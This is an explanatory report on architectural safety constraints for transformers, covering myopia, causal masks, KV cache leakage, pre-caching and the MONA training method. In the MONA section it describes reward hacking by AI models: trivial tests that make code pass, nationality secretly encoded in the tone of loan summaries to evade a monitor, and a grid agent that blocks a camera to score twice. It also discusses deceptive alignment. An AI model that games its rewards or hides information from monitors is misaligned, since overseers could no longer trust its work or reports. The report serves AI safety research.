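# Architectural safety constraints and how trained networks get around them

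## What a network's design fixes and what training decides

An architectural constraint is a limit set by how the parts of an AI system are connected, and it holds whatever the system learns. Some safety proposals rely on such limits to secure one of three properties. Myopia is a family of properties in which a system's computation or aims do not reach beyond its present step or episode. The LessWrong post *how llms are and are not myopic* describes it as a much-discussed remedy for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Statelessness means that the output depends only on the present input, so the system cannot carry a plan from one use to the next. An interpretable bottleneck is a point that information must pass through in a form people can read. Its appeal, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni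 and colleagues, 2025), is that a monitor could find the intent to misbehave in a system's written reasoning.

Most of the systems this report covers are large language models built as transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. How much the design can guarantee depends on how the network runs and how developers train it.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are usually a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. For each input token, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) and revises it in a series of layers. A small transformer has around ten layers and a very large one has a hundred or more. The network computes each revision using numbers called weights, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use.

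A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to those probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces its next token, including its own output so far.

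Each layer has two parts. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write them as follows, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, while attention combines information across positions. The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at $i$ and all earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the vector at $i$. The causal mask excludes later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic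 AI*, 2026).

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026) builds a theory of data flow on this fact and notes that hybrid models are the exception, because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information across positions.

A later token cannot change an earlier token's keys and values, so the software can store them in the KV cache and reuse them. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes this cache as short-term, implicit memory: it holds a detailed record of each token, but the architecture fixes how the network reads it, with no separate command for looking something up or overwriting it.

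A result that layer 20 computed for one token is available from the cache to layer 21 and above for later tokens, but never to layer 5, even though it is already in memory. The explainer *information flow in transformers* says that if layer 5 could read it, the network would have to finish each token before starting the next, and training could no longer process all the positions of a text in parallel. So when a model generates text, only the sampled token goes back to the first layer.

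### Gradients, rewards and the barrier at the token

In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in existing text. The loss is a number that is higher the less probability the network gave to the actual next token. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the computation to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. These values make up the gradient. Gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over an enormous amount of text.

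Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model writes its own output, a grader scores it, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method to train reasoning models to write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning in text, before the answer. According to Korbak and colleagues, this phase treats the chain of thought much like the network's internal activations, in that nobody supervises it directly and training changes it based on whether it led to a high-scoring answer.

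Backpropagation can only send gradient through steps that respond smoothly to small changes. Attention responds smoothly, so a loss at a late position sends gradient back through the keys and values to the computation at earlier positions. Sampling is a gradient barrier because it picks a discrete token. If a small change in the weights moves the probability of "an" from 0.60 to 0.61, the sampled token either stays the same or becomes a different one, and there is no token halfway between "an" and "a" from which to take a derivative. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning in current models passes any gradient from the input layer of one forward pass to the output layer of the one before.

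It would be a mistake to conclude that the barrier shields the text from training pressure. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, worked out in general form what an algorithm can do when a random draw blocks the path. For a sampled output $x$ with score $f(x)$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[f(x)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(x;\theta)\Big]$$

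The right-hand side needs the value of the score, not its derivative. Over a sequence of draws, the formula multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the scores that come later, so a reward at the end of a thousand-token chain of thought can change the weights that produced the first token. The reward can make a token more or less likely, but it doesn't indicate how the token's content should change to suit the next layer. Sheffield and colleagues think this difference matters for readability. Gradients that ran through the tokens could turn them into whatever was useful to the next layer, regardless of human meaning, whereas reinforcement learning searches mostly among outputs shaped by pretraining on human text. This argument describes a tendency and does not guarantee that reinforcement learning keeps the text readable.

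### Three strengths of claim

When somebody says that a design guarantees a property, the claim can be one of three rather different things.

It may hold for every possible setting of the weights. Claims of this kind follow from the wiring diagram alone, and one can check them before training starts. Take sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to the latest $W$ positions. Each layer can extend the reach of the network by at most $W-1$ positions, so, as DeLise and Cromelin derive, a network of $L$ layers cannot depend on anything more than $L(W-1)$ positions back. With 32 layers and a window of 512 that comes to 16,352 positions, and no amount of training will add one more. (A related quantity, the opaque serial depth that *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines, measures the longest chain of computation between interpretable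 bottlenecks.)

The claim may instead hold for the weights that training tends to find. Korbak and colleagues state a principle that combines this kind of claim with the previous one. They write that for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers *must* use the chain of thought as working memory, and that *by default* humans can understand it. The first part follows from the architecture, because information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought. The second part depends on a tendency, learned in pretraining, to use words roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning on outcomes could erode this tendency. Only measurements on trained models can settle whether it has.

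The weakest claims hold only if the network uses its parts as the designer intended. One example is the claim that deleting the oldest entries from a KV cache makes the network forget those tokens. After the deletion, the network can no longer read those entries directly. But the information is gone only if each remaining entry holds information about its own token alone, which the design does not guarantee.

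DeLise and Cromelin tested this on five open-weight models, without training them for it. They put a secret code early in a prompt, followed it with filler, and kept only the latest 512 cache positions. At the end they asked for the code, offering four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Just after the code's own entry had left those 512 positions, the two small Qwen models scored 32% and 47%, Llama 8B 82%, Mistral 7B 97% and Muse Glimmer 100%. Entries for later tokens had picked up information about the code while it was still visible. When the researchers instead discarded the cache and recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens, accuracy on a code just outside that window averaged 24.4%, about the same as guessing.

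These distances are short, only a few tokens past the edge. In a variant with a longer introduction to the code, ten positions past the edge, Mistral and Glimmer still scored 89% and 96%, while Llama dropped to 56% and the Qwen models were near chance. The path existed in all five models, but they used it to different degrees. Mistral and Glimmer may do best because their published designs both include sliding windows, though the paper presents this as a hypothesis to test.

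### The causal mask, worked through

If each word in the sentence "Our auditor is an accountant" is one token, token 3 is "is" and token 5 is "accountant". During training, the network receives the whole sentence at once, which raises the question of whether the answer at token 5 could leak into its internal state at token 3.

The state at position 3 cannot depend on token 5. The vector that enters the first layer at position 3 depends only on token 3. Attention adds information from positions 1 to 3, and the MLP uses only the vector at position 3. If the vectors at positions 1 to 3 don't depend on token 5 when they enter a layer, they don't depend on it when they leave, and the same reasoning applies to every layer above. Changing token 5 from "accountant" to "optimist" therefore leaves the state at "is", in position 3, exactly as it was. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*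 (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) states formally that the output at position $i$ depends only on tokens $1$ to $i$ and the weights as applied at those positions.

For two reasons, the mask does not guarantee that the state at token 3 concerns only token 4, the token the network has to predict there.

Predicting token 4 well may require predicting token 5 too. After "Our auditor is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun to come, which those words already suggest. The mask blocks information from token 5, but the network can still compute information about it from the tokens to the left.

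The other reason lies in training. Write $\ell_j$ for the expected loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the weights as applied at position $i$. The weights are the same at every position, so the full gradient, in Wu and colleagues' derivation, is a double sum:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction made at position $i$. The terms with $j>i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to improve later predictions, which use the result through attention. Training therefore favors storing information at token 3 that is useful for later predictions, whether or not it helps predict token 4.

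Trained models do hold such guesses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave the Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and decomposed the internal activity at the last word into separate features, some of which stood for "accountant". Setting these planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an" in cases where a model had correctly chosen it, and multiplying them by five raised that probability in cases where the model had failed. The interventions made almost no difference where the right answer was "a", the more common article, which a model can get right by default. Deleting a feature and watching the output change is better evidence than decoding the feature, because a network may contain information it never uses.

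Planning depended a good deal on model size. The smallest models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) always chose "a", and of the five models studied this way, only the one with 14 billion reliably produced "an" when it should. On rhyming couplets, the same family showed little sign of choosing a rhyme in advance and writing the line towards it. All these models have a causal mask, so the mask does not determine whether a model plans.

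A network's wiring diagram can't show whether it settles on a rhyme in advance, so this has to be tested on the trained model. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined two models of similar size from different developers at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a model could settle on the coming rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break, and steering the model there changes the rhyme it writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matching feature is inactive at the line break, and steering there does not work. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies a stricter test to such positions by swapping in the internal state from a run that was heading for a different rhyme and checking whether the output follows.

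### Paths, capacity and meaning

A designer can remove a path or limit how much information it carries, but neither change determines what the information on the remaining paths means.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured how much wiring alone makes parts of a network specialise. They built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half its own handwritten digit. The halves could solve the task by exchanging a single bit, whether a digit was odd or even, so each could have specialised in its own digit. With about 18% of the possible cross-connections, a network that is already strongly modular on a standard measure, there was little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures of specialisation, it began to rise only below 1%, or fewer than 100 connections in each direction out of 10,000 possible. The networks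 were tiny and the task artificial, so the thresholds will not carry over to a language model. The experiment is evidence for architectural constraints as well as against them, because a sufficiently narrow channel did change what the halves learned.

The sampled token is a narrow channel. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that decoding reduces the whole top-layer vector to one token, which can carry at most $\log_2|V|$ bits for a vocabulary of size $|V|$. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is under 17 bits, so a chain of thought of a thousand tokens can carry up to about 16,600 bits. The bound would be the same if the tokens were a private code.

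## Myopia: several properties under one name

A causal mask stops a transformer from reading later tokens, but the network can still compute information in advance that helps predict them. Whether such a network counts as myopic depends on the definition. Researchers who proposed myopia as a safety property have meant several different things by it, and a system can have one of these properties without the others.

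### What the word can mean

The strictest version is cognitive myopia, in which a system does not think about the future at all. The 2023 post *how llms are and are not myopic* describes this as likely to be a serious handicap, since many tasks require some planning or anticipation.

A looser requirement is that the system computes only what it needs for its current output. It may predict the future if doing so improves that output. For example, a network meets this requirement if it predicts "accountant" and therefore writes "an", but not if it stores a result at token 3 solely for use at token 9.

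A system is value-myopic if its goals place no value on future states or rewards. A value-myopic predictor's only goal is therefore to make its next prediction accurate.

A consequence-blind system ignores the effects of its own output. A forecaster who predicts rain for the weekend without considering that the forecast will keep people at home is thinking ahead, but is consequence-blind. Training is consequence-blind if it gives no credit for an output's effects on later inputs.

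In reinforcement learning the horizon is explicit. An agent at step $t$ usually learns to maximise a discounted sum of rewards up to the last step $T$ of an episode:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ leaves only $r_t$, which makes the training myopic per step. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a post by Hubinger and a co-author, calls an agent with this kind of objective time-limited myopic. With $\gamma$ above zero, the training is myopic per episode. A chess program that learns from the result of each game may give up a knight now to win forty moves later, but it gains nothing by losing this game to win the next.

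An episode in this sense is the period over which an action's consequences can still affect a weight update. This is not always the unit the developer has in mind. If one chat influences the next, the episode may extend beyond a single chat.

Myopia is independent of memory. A myopic agent can remember everything it has seen, and a system that forgets everything after each use can still aim at an outcome a year away.

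### Three systems put to the test

The definitions classify some systems differently. Three examples are a transformer pretrained on human text, a chess engine that searches several moves ahead and wipes its search after each move, and a model trained on fixed records to output the action a certain planner would take next, one action per run. For the two trained models, the entries below describe what training rewards, which the finished model may or may not have adopted.

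| Property | Pretrained predictor | Chess engine | Imitator of a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the future altogether | no | no | no |
| Computes only what the present output needs | no | yes | yes |
| Values only the present output's score | yes in what it predicts, no in how it divides its effort | no | yes |
| Ignores the effects of its outputs | yes, on fixed text | no | yes |

All three model the future. The engine does so by design. The imitator has to do something similar in any situation its records don't cover, because it can't produce the planner's choice without working out roughly what the planner would. The post's example for the predictor is a chess game in the training text, where considering the opponent's reply helps predict a strong player's next move.

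The engine chooses each move entirely for its effect on later positions, so it is neither value-myopic nor consequence-blind. But its horizon ends with the game, and its search covers only what happens on the board.

The predictor is the awkward case. The post argues that pretraining is not value-myopic, because gradients flow back through attention and the model will therefore give up some accuracy on the next token for accuracy further on. A comment under the post offers a small model that makes this claim more exact. The data are triplets $(x, z_1, z_2)$. A shared part $f$ reads $x$, and two further parts make the predictions:

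$$y=f(x),\qquad \hat z_1=g_1(y),\qquad \hat z_2=g_2(y,z_1)$$

The losses on both predictions train $f$, but only the loss on $z_1$ trains $g_1$. Suppose that $x$ is 10 and the right answers are the tenth and eleventh Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89. If $g_2$ is too small to compute 89 unaided, $g_1$ could output 55.0000000000034, with the ninth number, 34, in the last decimals, so that $g_2$ would only have to add 34 and 55. Training does not produce this trick, because $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$ during training and not the output of $g_1$. The gradient for $g_1$ does not include the loss on $z_2$ in any case, so the extra decimals would only make its prediction less accurate.

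If the shared part $f$ is too small to serve both predictions perfectly, however, training settles on a compromise, and the prediction of $z_1$ may get worse to improve the prediction of $z_2$. In a transformer, this means that pretraining does not reward the network for outputting a worse prediction than the best it has, but does reward it for spending less computation on the current token than it could. Other commenters under the post pointed out that this trade-off arises only because capacity is limited.

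The same small model shows what consequence-blindness adds. Suppose $z_1=0$ always leads to $z_2=0$, while $z_2$ is hard to predict after $z_1=1$. A system that chose its predictions to make later ones easier would predict $z_1=0$ too often. Training on fixed data doesn't reward this, because the next item is the same whatever the model predicted.

### Which of them a designer can build in

A designer cannot make a network cognitively myopic by restricting its wiring, unless the restrictions leave it too weak to anticipate anything. The network works out the future from the past, so there is no input for the future to disconnect.

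A designer can get further with the requirement to compute only what the present output needs. The post describes transformers with stop-gradients in the attention layers. Later positions can still read earlier results, but the losses at later positions no longer shape them. In informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, four such transformers competed with four ordinary ones, at sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss of performance was minimal at the smallest size and grew with scale. The post gives no numbers and warns against treating the result as strong evidence. (Wu, Morris and Levine later ran controlled experiments on this kind of pre-caching.)

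A stop-gradient removes the pressure to prepare for later tokens, but it does not guarantee myopia for every setting of the weights. The path through attention stays open, and a network could still end up using it.

Consequence-blindness depends on the training text being causally independent of the model's own outputs, so it weakens as more of that text comes from language models. Reinforcement learning on whole answers removes it, because an early token then gets credit for what it leads to.

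Value myopia depends on the training objective, but *Open Problems with Myopia*, the forum version of Hubinger's post, warns that myopic training is not sufficient to produce myopic cognition. *Non-myopia stories* describes six ways a model could end up non-myopic. For example, it might simulate humans and adopt their long-term goals, or training might have an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) towards long-term goals.

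### Why myopia looked like protection against deception

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes deceptive alignment as sacrificing reward now for reward later. A system that values only the present step has no motive to do this. Nor does it have a motive to gather resources or resist shutdown, which also pay off only later. Hubinger's standard example of such a system is an agent that imitates a human one step at a time and would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier.

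Other safety methods also depend on myopia. In AI safety via debate, two systems argue against each other. *Non-myopia stories* compares a series of such debates to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which debaters that looked beyond the current debate could cooperate with each other.

This protection has known gaps. An agent that cares only about the present step might reason that its copies at other steps think exactly as it does, so if it makes a sacrifice for them, they will have done the same for it. It could then act as though it cared about the whole sequence. *how llms are and are not myopic* adds that consequence-blindness does not directly constrain behaviour. A consequence-blind predictor of power-seeking people will output power-seeking actions on behalf of the person it simulates.

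### The objection from far-reaching plans

*A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2021) made a myopic optimiser the first step of a plan for building advanced AI safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, replied in the comments that this step was the whole difficulty. A commenter called TekhneMakre explained the reasoning behind the reply, and Yudkowsky endorsed that explanation.

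1. The tasks that would justify such a system, such as designing a working nanoscale machine, require outputs with particular effects hours or days after someone acts on them.
2. If a system's plans reliably have particular far-off effects, something reasoned about those effects while producing the plans.
3. In a system assembled from parts, this reasoning happens either inside a part or through the way the parts work together.
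4. A part that reasons about far-off effects is not myopic. If the reasoning arises from the parts working together, the assembly as a whole is a non-myopic reasoner, and the myopia of its parts matters no more than the fact that a transistor contains no model of the future.

An assembly of myopic parts is therefore either too weak for the task or not myopic.

Hubinger accepted that far-reaching plans need far-reaching reasoning, but denied that he had proposed an assembly. He calls a system myopic if its optimisation is aimed at an objective that refers only to its own next action, not to the action's consequences. His example is a model that tries to output whatever HCH would output. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of the same arrangement, each of which can consult further copies. A model with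 this aim might reason at length about distant consequences, because HCH would, but it would use the results only to match HCH's answer, and deceiving its overseers would not improve the match.

The commenter dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, answered that a faithful copy of a deceptive process is deceptive, and that an unfaithful copy that loses the deception will probably lose the useful planning too, since both come from the same reasoning about consequences. Hubinger agreed about the faithful copy and said one should therefore imitate a process that would not deceive. HCH is imitated because running it directly would take too much computation. He also conceded that HCH is probably too weak for the tasks in question, and suggested stronger objectives, such as finding the hypothesis that scores best on HCH's prior and the evidence combined.

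The objection succeeds against cognitive myopia in any system strong enough to matter. It does not settle whether value myopia is possible, because reasoning about distant effects does not show that a system values any of them. Hubinger's reply, however, lacks two things it needs: a process that is both safe and powerful enough to be worth copying, and a way to train a model that really aims to copy it. He was pessimistic that imitation training alone could produce such a model. He thinks a model that merely behaves like the person it imitates has probably learned some other objective that happens to produce similar behaviour.

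### Would training prefer a myopic imitator?

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions when several fit the data. If a myopic imitator is simpler than a deceptive system that scores equally well, this tendency would favor the imitator. An analysis written under Hubinger's mentorship tried to measure the difference in complexity in bits.

It assumes that training picks at random among the programs that fit the data, and that each additional bit of length halves a program's chances. A program 20 bits longer than its rival is then about a million times less likely. Pretraining has already given the network a model of the world, and the functions in that model come free, so only the instructions that use them add to the length. Functions in frequent use get short names. The cost of each name is

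$$-\log_2 P(\text{token}\mid\text{previous tokens})$$

By this measure, the myopic imitator looks simple. Any good model of the world contains some function for predicting how people respond, and the imitator only has to call it with the right person and situation. A deceptive system needs a goal, plus reasoning that leads from the goal to good behaviour in training. But the world model will get some responses wrong, and every correction the imitator has to memorise adds fully to its complexity. The imitator also cannot exploit quirks of the grading, which sometimes makes it lose the comparison.

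Myopic imitators usually won, but one of the two leading candidates was a predictor of the training set that generalises terribly in some cases. The analysis also includes a confident statement that its assumptions do not hold for current networks, so it is better read as a method than as evidence about real models. Oddly, the method implies that an algorithm could become simpler to specify once people have described it online under a name. Spelling out a four-part algorithm might take 60 bits, while a pointer to the named description could take about 40. The detailed comparison is therefore behind a scrambled link, so that simple web crawlers don't collect descriptions of deceptive algorithms for future training sets.

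### MONA: foresight from the overseer

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned per-step myopia into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A hack counts as multi-step if at least two steps are jointly necessary for the reward and none is enough alone.

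Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises the present reward plus all expected later rewards:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA replaces the sum over later steps with a single term:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The model plays through whole episodes in training. The software then splits each episode into single steps, adds $r^A$ to each step's reward, and runs the usual update as if every step were a complete episode, so a reward earned at step 2 cannot reinforce the choice made at step 1. The network's architecture is unchanged, so the myopia comes entirely from the training procedure.

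Farquhar and colleagues state the effect as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a causal path runs from its action, through that variable, to something it is optimising. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they stop at the state the action directly produces, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The path through approval leaves a gap, because the agent still has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer.

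### What the experiments found

In the first of three test environments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to exploit this. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. The ordinary model earned more of the measured reward but did worse than the MONA model on held-out tests. The researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

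The loan environment tested for hidden messages. The model summarised a loan application while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

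MONA reached roughly that ceiling. Ordinary training exceeded it with almost no penalties from the monitor, by describing the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but did not affect the MONA model's. The monitor did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded it in the tone of the summary, perhaps because it already tended to avoid the subject before training.

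The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Using data that Farquhar and colleagues released, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, and MONA with 0.0% and 99.9%. When Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA to an agent that always hacked, the agent learned to stop, so the method can remove the hack as well as keep an agent from finding it.

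The result depends on how the overseer sets the approval. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen model finished each episode, and the quality of its decision served as the approval. The hidden messages came back because the model learned to slant its summaries in ways the frozen model picked up. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help. At the other end, the overseer actually runs the episode to its end and grades the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Giving the prediction to a more capable party can also backfire. Traders in a prediction market might notice the coded nationality, expect a high reward, and push the approval up without telling anyone why.

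### What it costs, and what has followed

Long-range plans need long-range reasoning, and MONA gets that reasoning from the overseer, which limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval reflects perfect foresight, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects the value of continuing as the expert would. But they doubt that it could find something like move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and which looked like a blunder to top players until the game was over. They don't estimate how much this limit reduces performance on realistic tasks, and they advise against using MONA on the systems of early 2025.

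Lengthening the horizon from one step to $M$ steps can recover some performance, but in the grid world it also brought back hacking. The trade-off is not smooth. In one small example from the paper, a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns $-91$.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that checks for each test's input and returns the expected answer, so the designer has to keep steps short enough for the overseer to judge. A model could also carry out multi-step hacks for reasons it acquired elsewhere, for instance from a "character" that developers tried to instil, because MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would have added.

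More recent work suggests that the danger lies in long tasks. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, measures reward hacking as a gap in percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with under 10,000 lines of reference code and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000. *SpecBench* attributes the increase to the number of interacting pieces, so some of it may not be multi-step hacking in MONA's sense. More capable models had smaller gaps. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists MONA among the remedies for deception by AI agents.

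Heath's pilot experiments address the more practical question of where good approval would come from. In the original grid-world experiments, the agent's approval was computed from a policy already known to be right, but real overseers have no such policy. Heath instead trained two classifiers, one to estimate the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour and the other the chance that it was part of a hack, and used the difference as the approval. The best run showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that usually fails at the task has had little opportunity to learn the hack either.

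## How trained systems look beyond the step they are scored on

Pretraining scores a network on one token at a time, but what the network computes at that token can also affect its score on later ones. In a comment under *how llms are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a model with a shared part and two predictors, which shows what the network may give up as a result.

### A trade between two predictions

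Suppose that the shared part $f$, which feeds both $g_1$ (the predictor of $z_1$) and $g_2$ (the predictor of $z_2$), has room for only one feature of the input, and that the choice is between features A and B:

| Feature kept by $f$ | Accuracy on $z_1$ | Accuracy on $z_2$ | Summed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.0 = 0.1 |

Both errors train $f$, so training selects feature B. The prediction of $z_1$ is then wrong 10% of the time, although feature A would have made it perfect. If only the error on $z_1$ trained $f$, it would keep A. If $f$ had room for both features, it would keep both and lose no accuracy on $z_1$.

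This trade still gives $g_1$ no incentive to distort its prediction, because a distorted prediction would not reach $g_2$ during training. So $g_1$ learns to predict as well as it can from feature B.

Oesterheld points out that this depends on $g_2$ receiving the true $z_1$. If $g_2$ received the output of $g_1$ instead, training would push $f$ to influence that output in whatever way helped $g_2$. Language models trained with reinforcement learning are in a similar position, because they read their own output.

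### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Every position in a transformer resembles the shared part $f$, because its internal state contributes to the next prediction and, through attention, to later ones. In the myopia post's example, language models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as they read its name, even though the next word is almost certainly "is".

Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for this kind of preparation. In pre-caching, the network computes something useless for the present prediction because it will help with later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that most help the present prediction also happen to be useful later, and later positions use them. Only pre-caching can involve a sacrifice like the one in Oesterheld's model.

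To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues removed the off-diagonal terms from the gradient, those that adjust the computation at one position to improve later predictions. Conjecture's stop-gradients had the same purpose. The weights $\tilde\theta$ that this myopic training produces should satisfy

$$\tilde{\theta}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\ldots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

In words, if all earlier positions use $\tilde\theta$, no other weights at the present position would give a lower loss on the present prediction, summed over positions. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best network of this kind and the best network overall. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such weights under certain conditions on the loss, including strong convexity. The losses of real networks are not strongly convex, so the theorem supports the method but does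 not guarantee that it works in practice.

They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is needed only at the ten positions after $n$. A two-layer network can solve the task by computing one sine at each position in its first layer and adding up the previous ten sines in its second. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines in advance, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once.

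Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26 on this task. Ordinary networks had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on $p$, while myopic networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. At $p=0.01$ there is a 90% chance that no later position will use a given sine, but the ordinary network computed it anyway. A linear probe (a simple model trained to read a quantity off the internal state) recovered the sine from the first layer. The sine has almost no linear correlation with $x_n$, so the probe could not have recovered it from $x_n$ alone.

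Natural language showed much less pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters each, on text cut into pieces of 64 tokens:

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Reads earlier states supplied by the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Reads only the current token | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 1.93 of that, about 94%, from breadcrumbs alone. Because another model had done the preparation, the third version could devote all its computation to the present token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than ordinary GPT-2's, so ordinary GPT-2 gave up very little accuracy to prepare for later tokens.

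The gap between ordinary and myopically trained models grew with size in the Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at least from the 70-million model upwards. This evidence is weaker because the researchers started from ordinary pretrained models and continued training them myopically. Part of the gap may reflect how hard it is for a larger model to unlearn what it has already learned. But in informal experiments, Conjecture also found that myopic training reduced performance more in larger models.

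### Shared weights as a third route

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic transformers might be safer or easier to interpret, if everything they compute serves the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe how a transformer can compute features that don't, through what they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at position 9, the loss there trains the weights to compute it, and the same weights may then compute it at position 3, where it is no use. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, because circuit sharing needs no gradient from position 9 back to the state at position 3.

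They also traced what each part of the gradient contributed in a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The network represents these squares less accurately than the others, but still better than chance. For these squares, the contribution from next-move prediction was indistinguishable from zero, while those from pre-caching and circuit sharing were both positive.

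Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found that myopic training hurt performance much more than it had in Wu and colleagues' work with GPT-2. The tiny models had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. The myopic models encoded parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones, so something other than simple syntax accounted for their worse performance.

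The two gaps are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues block the gradient before the network computes keys and values from earlier states, so the key and value weights can still learn to serve later tokens. Rofin and colleagues block it after that step, which keeps those weights from learning this and may explain part of their larger gap.

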